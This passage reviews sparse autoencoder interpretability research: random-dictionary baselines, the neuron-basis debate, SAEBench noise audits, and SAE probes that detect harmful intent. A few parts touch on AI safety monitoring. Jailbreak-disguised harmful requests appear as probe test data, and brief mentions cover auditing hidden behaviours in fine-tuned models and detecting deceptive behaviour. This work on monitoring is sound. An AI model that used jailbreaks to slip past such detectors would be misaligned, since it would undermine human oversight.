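### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions are random and never change. Only the encoder and the biases learn.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions are random and never change, so chance largely decides which texts activate a feature. The SAE learns the activation thresholds and the decoder.
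- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

In ordinary training, a JumpReLU SAE already explained 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved. This led the team to suspect that SAEs reduce their error mainly through small adjustments to random directions, which motivated the soft-frozen version.

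The SAEs had 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B, and each was trained on 500 million tokens. The paper's main result is that the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 for the baselines against 0.90 for the SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72).

In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features from up to 15 passages, then judged which of 100 other passages activated the feature. Half of the 100 did, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing measured how well the single best feature identified concepts such as a person's profession or the language of a text.

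The researchers tested causal editing with RAVEL. In a sentence such as "Paris is in France", they replaced some of the feature values on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts about Paris, such as its language. The score averages success on these two requirements.

The three headline figures come from more than one baseline. The table gives averages over three seeds for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active features per token.

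| Measure | Trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Sparse probing, best feature | 0.721 | 0.659 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Sparse probing, best five | 0.849 | 0.723 | 0.797 | 0.731 |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |

The probing figure of 0.69 is from the frozen decoder, and the editing figure of 0.73 is from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder's interpretability figure is 0.88 in the main text. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure.

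Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features fire, which the encoder determines. In both decoder baselines the encoder was trained freely, so the part being scored was not random. The frozen encoder is the better control for these two tests, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7. Its probing accuracy of 0.638 is still about three-fifths of the way from guessing to the trained SAE, which is high for a random encoder. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

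In the decoder baselines, a feature can fire on a recognisable concept even though its decoder direction stays close to a random vector. A good description of when a feature fires therefore may not predict what steering with its direction will do.

### Whether a soft-frozen decoder is random

The most striking headline result, the tie on causal editing, comes from the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues argue that this decoder cannot learn meaningful directions. They calculate that the chance that a given concept's direction is within reach of any feature is below one in $10^{315}$.

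That calculation concerns a perfect match, and a feature can be useful without one. At the limit of its freedom, a soft-frozen direction has the form

$$d_i = 0.8\, r_i + 0.6\, u_i$$

where $r_i$ is its random starting direction and $u_i$ is any direction of length one at right angles to $r_i$. Training chooses $u_i$. If a concept's direction is at right angles to $r_i$, training can set $u_i$ equal to it, which gives the feature a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. Among 73,728 random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's residual stream, the best starting point already has a similarity of about 0.1 with the concept, so a feature can reach about 0.68. That is just under the 0.7 that most retraining studies accept as a match. "Partly trained" would be a better description of this baseline than "random".

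The paper's own results also show that the tie with trained SAEs disappears once the directions are really random. When the team tightened the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The tighter limit lowers the similarity a direction can reach with one at right angles to its starting position from about 0.6 to 0.3. Korznikov and colleagues describe the probing and editing scores as largely stable across the three limits they tried, and they are right that the drop is small given how severe the constraint is. With completely fixed directions, however, the editing score was about 0.55.

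Editing scores on the other layers are weak evidence either way, because the trained and random dictionaries scored alike mainly because editing hardly worked with any of them. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.512 and the baselines scored between 0.491 and 0.509. On Llama 3 8B, the trained SAE scored 0.533 and the baselines scored between 0.482 and 0.519. An edit that changes nothing fails the first requirement of the test and passes the second, so it should score about 0.5. One of the Llama baselines collapsed during training, with an explained variance of zero, and still scored 0.485.

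The trained SAEs also did better in statistical tests than the word "match" suggests. They were significantly better than the baselines in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one feature and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With only three seeds, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two methods perform equally. The probing gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is about as large as the variation between the trained SAE's seeds, a problem that also affects other uses of this benchmark.

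SAE features may be meaningful as groups even if single features are not. Korznikov and colleagues tested this defence of SAEs with the five best features for each concept. The trained SAEs beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider marginal. They also point out that people label individual features and steer with them, so an SAE whose features were meaningful only in groups would not support those uses.

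The study is strong evidence that good benchmark scores are not enough to validate a dictionary, particularly for probing, where even random encoders score well above chance. It doesn't show that trained SAEs are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They suggest that anyone who proposes a new type of SAE should train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure separately. This control again most weakens the claim that features are the model's own units, because researchers had used these scores as evidence for it. It has no direct bearing on demonstrations like Golden Gate Claude, which do not rely on RAVEL or probing scores.

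### The synthetic test and its two versions

The same paper also tests SAEs on synthetic data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, each with 3,200 features and an L0 of 20 to match the data. Matryoshka SAEs learn a hierarchy of smaller and larger dictionaries at once.

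The February 2026 version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reported that SAEs recovered 9% of the true features while explaining 71% of the variance. The ICML 2026 abstract is more precise, giving 7% to 9% for three of the four SAE types. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43% under the same conditions. In an easier test, where all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 (about 0.1%).

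The near-perfect TopK result shows that the task is solvable, at least in its easy version, and that the other three types of SAE fail at it. The earlier wording suggested that SAEs in general cannot recover the features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeds because its strict limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions.

The low percentages in the harder version are also less surprising than they look. There, the features' probabilities of firing are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. The most common fraction $q$ of the features then accounts for roughly

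$$1 - 10^{-4.3q}$$

of all feature activity. For $q = 0.09$ this is 59%, and for $q = 0.43$ it is almost 99%. An SAE that finds only the commonest 9% of features has therefore found most of what happens in the data. Explained variance gives no warning that the rare features are missing. All four types explained about 71% of the variance, whether they had recovered 7% of the features or 43%.

TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. With 100 active features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.83, compared with 0.38 to 0.50 for the other three, although all four explained at least 84% of the variance.

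Korznikov and colleagues nonetheless doubt that TopK is better on real language models, because frozen TopK SAEs on Gemma again scored close to trained ones. This inference conflicts with their main conclusion. If the standard tests cannot distinguish a good dictionary from a random one, a near tie on those tests cannot show that TopK has failed to find the right features. These experiments do not establish whether TopK keeps its advantage on real activations.

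### The case for plain neurons

Neurons were the original control, and both of Anthropic's founding studies found them less interpretable than features. In October and November 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and in Anthropic's Fellows programme argued that neurons had been underrated.

Most current models use a type of neuron that multiplies two quantities. For neuron $i$,

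$$a_i(x) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, o_i$$

where $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's input directions, $o_i$ is its output direction and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The sum resembles an SAE's reconstruction, with $o_i$ in place of the decoder direction, but it is the MLP's exact output, so there is no reconstruction error. Because $u_i \cdot x$ can be positive or negative, each neuron has two sides, or "poles", which can have different meanings.

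Nick Cammarata calls this view a "working hypothesis" in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. He had started the OpenAI project that introduced automated interpretability scores in 2023. That project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, he now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

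Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity to neurons starting to respond to related inputs during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its inputs were unrelated. He warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing, and advises against relying on a single score.

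Goodfire's companion paper has firmer numbers. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The team reports three results:

- Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.
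- Most neurons had one causal role, or one that far outweighed the rest. The team identified roles by tracing which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output.
- AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons by running experiments. From a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would make the neuron fire, compared with random text. Activity simulated from the descriptions also repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching a neuron off, where the neuron was strongly active.

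The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is better evidence than the 95% figure, which comes from an easy comparison with random text. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on two unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds the token "John", since the tool is called John the Ripper. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention John.

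Shone and Dunlap found that, in the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once at most about 1% of the time. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Recalling a fact usually involved many neurons, but they generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The 1% figure is compatible with the 2023 findings because it measures something else. Bricken and colleagues asked whether a neuron's inputs had a common theme, and by that test the "John" neuron would look polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap's definition is more relevant to how the model produces its output, but the older test still matters to someone who wants to tell what the text is about from a neuron's activity.

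In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety tasks. Neurons they selected without training generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output directions steered models about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

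### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's sparsity figure comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and counted the neurons it had to keep active on each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

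Spread over 62 layers, 286,000 neurons is about 4,600 per layer, far more than the few dozen or few hundred features an SAE typically uses. The comparison is rough because replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, often at just one layer, also raises the loss. But it does show that a small percentage of neurons can still be too many for a person to read.

One "shared" expert in Goodfire's own model is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. According to inneratom-ai's calculation, including this expert means the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, 12% were enough for Goodfire's model, so it is still sparser than the dense models.

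The router may also be part of the reason neurons look selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on the texts. Interpretability is meant to help with behaviour nobody has anticipated, so the post asks for tests on patterns the model must learn from the prompt itself, nonsense, rare tokens that trigger strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass safety training. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on any of these.

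Neurons may not be able to replace many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, because these SAEs work on the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons. She argues that the residual stream needs compression much more and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, clean neurons are evidence mainly against dictionaries trained on MLP activations, such as Bricken and colleagues', and not against the original reason for training SAEs on the residual stream.

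Research on transcoders, SAE-like networks that predict an MLP's output from its input, gives some support to the case for neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In late layers, nearly half of the active features matched a single neuron in their encoder and decoder directions and in when they fired. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model performs a task.

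These findings differ sharply from those in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, where Nanda found that only 4% of features were well explained by a single neuron. Both results can be correct, because he used a one-layer model and counted all the features in an SAE's dictionary, not only those active in late layers.

The neuron studies weaken the general claim that features are more interpretable than neurons in language models, but they do not overturn the original comparisons. The 90%, 95% and 1% figures are all for neurons alone, and agents that run experiments might produce better descriptions of SAE features too. Learned features still do better than neurons on standard automated scores. A fair retest would take neurons and SAE features from the same modern model, describe both with the same tools and, as Bricken and colleagues did, have raters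 score them blind.

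## Whether evaluation scores and usefulness claims hold up

A random dictionary can score respectably on benchmarks, so the benchmarks need checking too. Researchers usually justify a new type of SAE by showing that it scores slightly higher than earlier ones, which is good evidence only if the scores are precise and measure something real. Another way to judge SAEs is to compare them with simpler methods on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests.

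### SAEBench and its measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) introduced the standard benchmark in *SAEBench*. Until then, most developers had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstruct activations at a given L0. An SAE with unlimited features and an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct activations perfectly without explaining anything, by using a separate feature for every possible activation.

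SAEBench has eight measures. Three cover reconstruction, feature absorption, and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge from a model. The other five are meant to capture general quality.

Sparse probing picks the $k$ features that differ most between two classes of text and trains a simple classifier on them. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a language or a profession. For automated interpretability, GPT-4o-mini describes a feature and then predicts which of 14 passages activate it, and the score is an average over 1,000 features. RAVEL tests whether an edit can, for example, make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

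Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, the training data might contain only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can use gender to identify the profession. The test switches off the $N$ features most associated with gender and measures how much of the lost accuracy returns on balanced data:

$$\mathrm{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

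If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time, an unbiased one 90%, and the repaired one 69%, the score is 0.3.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier for each of several related classes, such as four professions. It then switches off the $N$ features that matter most to one classifier. The score is that classifier's drop in accuracy minus the average drop for the others. If accuracy falls by 12 percentage points for nurses and by an average of 2 points for the other professions, the score is 0.10.

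Karvonen and colleagues scored more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP) at typical L0 values, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well than some other types. The team warned that sparse probing barely distinguished the types and that some measures were noisy. Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear on the smaller model they tested, Pythia-160M.

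### Scoring the same SAE five times

SAEBench requires its measures to be deterministic, so that an SAE always gets the same score with the same seed. This makes results repeatable but hides how much they depend on the seed. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026) audited the five general measures and sae-probes, a later version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. It first scored one Gemma Scope SAE, with about 65,000 features, five times, using a different seed each time. The SAE never changed, so any variation had to come from the benchmark.

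| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
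| TPP, N = 500 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column gives the smallest gap between two SAEs, each scored once, that is unlikely to be noise. If one score has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. Five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, so the usual 95% threshold of 1.96 standard deviations rises to 2.776:

$$\Delta^{*} = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\, s$$

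For TPP with $N = 50$, the threshold for a reliable difference is $3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$. The SAE scored 0.094, so a rival would need at least 0.177 to be reliably better. With $N = 10$, the SAE's mean score is 0.025 and the threshold is 0.039, so even a score of zero would not be reliably worse. Averaging over several seeds lowers these thresholds.

RAVEL's low noise comes partly from averaging. Its two components, changing the target fact and preserving the others, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, but the standard deviation of their average was only 0.001. Evidently, runs that scored higher on one component scored lower on the other.

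Chanin found a similar pattern of noise on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for Llama 3.1 8B. The audit also served as a direct replication of nine scores that Karvonen and colleagues had released for another Gemma Scope SAE. Eight came within 0.012 of the released scores. The ninth, SCR with $N = 500$, was 0.042 lower, only slightly more than its standard deviation of 0.037.

### What the scores respond to

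Probing and automated interpretability test only an SAE's encoder, so their scores can be precise and still miss problems in the decoder. Korznikov and colleagues' results with random dictionaries were earlier evidence of this, and Chanin confirmed it by shuffling an SAE's decoder directions, so that each feature still fired on the same text but had another feature's direction. Automated interpretability and both kinds of probing gave practically the same scores as before, but RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell almost to zero.

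An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.694 for automated interpretability, compared with 0.790 for the trained one. A judge can get most of that score without understanding the feature, because 10 of the 14 test passages are random. If the feature is inactive in all 10, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 0.71.

The score is also an average over features, which can hide the ones that matter most. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind recommend also reporting a version that weights each feature's score $s_i$ by how often it fires, $p_i$:

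$$\bar{s} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

Suppose 9,900 features score 0.9 and each fires on one token in 10,000, while another 100 score 0.1 and each fires on half of all tokens. The ordinary average score is 0.89, but weighting each feature by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.12. The weighted average better describes the features someone would see active on a piece of text.

### Two measures that fail

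In a second test, Chanin repeatedly scored two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs as each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. A measure of quality should generally rise during training, and reconstruction, probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's overall score did. TPP and SCR fell for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR fell for the BatchTopK SAEs at every value of $N$. At $N = 10$, the usual setting according to Chanin, SCR dropped by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens for the two BatchTopK SAEs.

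The decline does not by itself prove the measures are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SCR scores get worse as most types of SAE get larger, and suggested that larger dictionaries split concepts into too many features. Longer training might have a similar effect, in which case scores on a test of how well an SAE isolates concepts should fall.

The third test is harder to dismiss because it used artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types, each with room for 4,096 features, and measured how closely their decoder directions matched the true feature directions. The table shows the rank correlation between this similarity and each score. A value of +1 means the score ranks the SAEs correctly, and −1 means it reverses the order.

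| Measure | Fewest features used | Middle setting | Most features used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

With large $N$, SCR gave better SAEs lower scores. Even with $N = 10$, a perfect dictionary, containing exactly the true features, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. A likely reason, which Chanin did not test, is that SCR always switches off the same number of features. If a good dictionary represents gender with two features, switching off ten also removes eight that the classifier may need, whereas a worse dictionary that spreads gender over ten features loses only those ten.

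TPP had almost no correlation with quality at $N = 10$. The correlation was stronger with more features, but it was stronger still when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room to learn. Chanin had included these rare features as a control, expecting no correlation, and concluded that TPP responds to some mixing of features and not directly to quality. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures.

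Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its scores soon neared the maximum. When the classifier could use 16 SAE features, it detected a single true feature with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, although the SAEs' similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin could not run automated interpretability or RAVEL on artificial data because both need real text and a real language model. So although RAVEL is precise, nobody has checked it against known features in this way.

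The exact correlations also depend on the artificial data. In three altered versions, SCR's correlation at $N = 10$ ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, although each version had only five trained SAEs.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Developers mostly compare variants of one design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE, with three seeds each. The versions differed only in how many smaller dictionaries the training sampled at each step. For each of 34 scores (mostly the same few measures at different settings), Chanin divided the variance into three parts:

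$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{version}}$ is the variance between versions, $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance between training seeds of one version, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ the variation during a single run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores passed this threshold. Three were closely related measures of reconstruction, and a fourth was the proportion of features that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL, sae-probes with one feature, and sae-probes with five features.

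For the other 27, differences between seeds and checkpoints mostly hid any difference between versions. With SCR at $N = 10$, a different version scored best for each of the three seeds. Chanin acknowledges that this could happen by chance, but a developer who trained each version once would have only one of those results to go on. The measures also ranked the SAEs differently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 for the four SAEs of different types and only 0.08 for the four similar ones.

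Some of this may not be due to the benchmark. The four versions might be about equally good in everything except reconstruction, in which case no other measure should separate them. Three seeds are also too few to estimate the shares precisely.

### The auditor and the published rankings

Chanin also co-authored SAEBench, implemented its absorption measure with Demian Till, and helped create the artificial data. The audit is therefore not fully independent, although a developer has little obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of a benchmark they worked on. The audit leaves out the absorption measure on the grounds that it diagnoses one particular fault and does not measure general quality. The main drawback is that one of the measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best remains unaudited.

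The audit weakens the published case for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. Three of their five wins were on SCR, TPP and sparse probing, and sparse probing separated the SAE types only slightly. However, Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported SCR at $N = 20$, where it still correlated positively with quality on the artificial data. They report a lead of 30% to 40% on SCR and absorption. Chanin measured an SCR score of 0.26 at $N = 20$, and a 30% lead on that score is about 0.08, well above the minimum reliable difference of 0.031. Noise is therefore unlikely to explain the SCR result, though what SCR measures remains in doubt. Claims that a small change to one design improved its score by a point or two are much less secure, especially if they rest on a single run.

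### Whether features make better classifiers

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAEs on a task with known correct answers, training classifiers, or "probes", to detect a concept from a language model's activations. If SAE features correspond to the concepts the model uses, a probe trained on only a few relevant features should need fewer examples and be less affected by misleading data than one trained on the raw activations.

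The team collected 113 yes-or-no datasets, ranging from recognising the names of basketball players to judging whether one sentence implies another. They mainly used Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs, and repeated the core tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard methods, all trained on the raw activations.

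With several SAEs and 113 datasets, an SAE probe will beat the baselines on some dataset by luck. To avoid counting such wins, the team simulated a practitioner who tries every method, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to test data. They measured whether adding SAE probes to the available methods improved test performance.

With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and having that option slightly lowered average performance. SAE probes also brought no meaningful improvement when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or when one class made up only 5% of it. For mislabelled data and for test data that differed from the training data, the team compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage on average.

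A feature for the phrase "living room" almost perfectly identified English sentences containing it, scoring 0.99 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. On French translations of the sentences, the score fell to 0.64 because the feature did not fire on the French phrase at all. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature worked in several languages, but users cannot assume that other features do.

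### How an earlier gain shrank

In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting text about biology. The team used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues looked only at the last token. For the baseline, the Anthropic team also took the maximum of each raw dimension of the activations across the prompt. This is a weak comparison because a single dimension usually has no particular meaning, so its maximum isn't informative.

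Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 of their datasets and also built a stronger baseline, which learns which tokens to pay attention to:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(x_t \cdot v), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation vector on token $t$. The learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ determines what the probe measures at each token.

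| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Highest activation in the prompt | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of last-token and attention probes | 8.7% |

The second row shows a ninefold improvement, but more than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline could also use the whole prompt. The team could not repeat Anthropic's test directly because they had no access to its dataset, which may be one of the minority on which SAEs help. They add that Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found an advantage for SAE probes on safety-related datasets, but only against baselines that used a single token. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they wanted SAEs to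 win.

The study also tested whether better SAEs make better probes. Across eight types of SAE, newer ones did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The benchmark gains that developers report therefore produced no clear benefit on this task.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, and an April 2024 update listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and doing more basic research on them. A year later, Smith and colleagues asked whether SAEs could compete with other methods on the safety task of detecting harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

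The team trained probes on harmful requests and harmless instructions, some of them disguised with "jailbreaks", which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They then tested the probes on new datasets with new jailbreaks. The test set also included harmless requests that contained harmful-sounding text, such as an instruction to repeat a passage in capital letters. The team expected that an ordinary linear probe might pick up accidental patterns in the training data, while a probe on a few meaningful features would generalise better.

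The linear probe did better on the new data than the probes built on SAE features. It scored above 0.999, where guessing gives 0.5. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also lost 0.04 to 0.05 on the new data, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

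The team could not tell whether the SAEs had failed to learn the concept or the model has no simple concept of harmful intent. In either case, they considered the result evidence against SAEs as a practical tool. This result and negative results from other studies, including the AxBench comparison of steering methods, led them to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They no longer expected SAEs to be a "game-changer" and suspected that the field had over-invested in them, though they did not call SAEs useless.

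The two probing studies are not independent replications. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both, and both used Gemma 2 9B at the same layer. The results on Llama 3.1 8B strengthen the evidence, as does an Apollo Research study, cited by Smith and colleagues, in which linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

SAEs did help the DeepMind team in one way, by revealing misleading clues in its datasets. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, and it worked because only the harmless dataset contained questions. The team removed the question-mark clue and similar ones before the final comparison. Removing them also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them and generalised less well.

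### Detecting known concepts and discovering unknown ones

In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) accept the negative results but point out that in each case the researchers had chosen the concept in advance, such as harmful intent. Many methods can find a concept that is already specified. They argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, because SAEs provide a long list of candidates.

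Their main evidence is a 2025 study led by Rajiv Movva, who is also one of the position paper's two lead authors. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) sets out its three steps:

1. An SAE turns each document in a collection into a list of feature strengths.
2. A statistical model selects the features that best predict an outcome, such as how many people click on a headline.
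3. A language model compares documents that activate each selected feature with documents that do not, and describes the difference as a hypothesis.

Peng and colleagues report that the sparse autoencoder method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and that human raters found its hypotheses more helpful. One hypothesis was that headlines mentioning surprise or shock get more engagement.

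Their other example is an Anthropic study of how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After the model wrote a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended in "rabbit". This suggested that the model plans its rhymes ahead, and further experiments that changed its activations supported the idea. The researchers did not need to guess in advance that "rabbit" would matter.

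The argument is strongest in explaining why absorption and disagreement between training runs do less harm in finding hypotheses than in classification. Once a researcher has used an SAE to form the hypothesis that surprise attracts clicks, they can label the headlines for surprise and test it without the SAE. A feature that misses some surprising headlines would be a poor detector, but it can still lead to the right hypothesis. An SAE that lacks a feature, however, can't lead a researcher to the corresponding hypothesis.

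The division between known and unknown concepts does not explain all the negative evidence, however. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs for discovery, by looking for unexpected faults in datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, they used an SAE to find that the AI text tended to end with a full stop and the human text with a space. They found the same pattern with logistic regression by checking which tokens in ordinary text it responded to most. In a well-known grammar dataset, they found sentences wrongly labelled as correct with both methods.

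SAEs did retain some advantages. A single SAE feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled grammar examples. An SAE can also suggest several explanations, while an ordinary probe gives only one direction. But the grammar result comes from one dataset, and neither advantage is evidence that SAEs generally find things simpler methods miss.

Searching thousands of features for ones that predict an outcome also produces false leads, as in the dead salmon experiment, so any resulting hypotheses need testing on new data. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines SAE-generated hypotheses with statistical tests designed for large numbers of them. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* lets researchers control for other variables when they select features.

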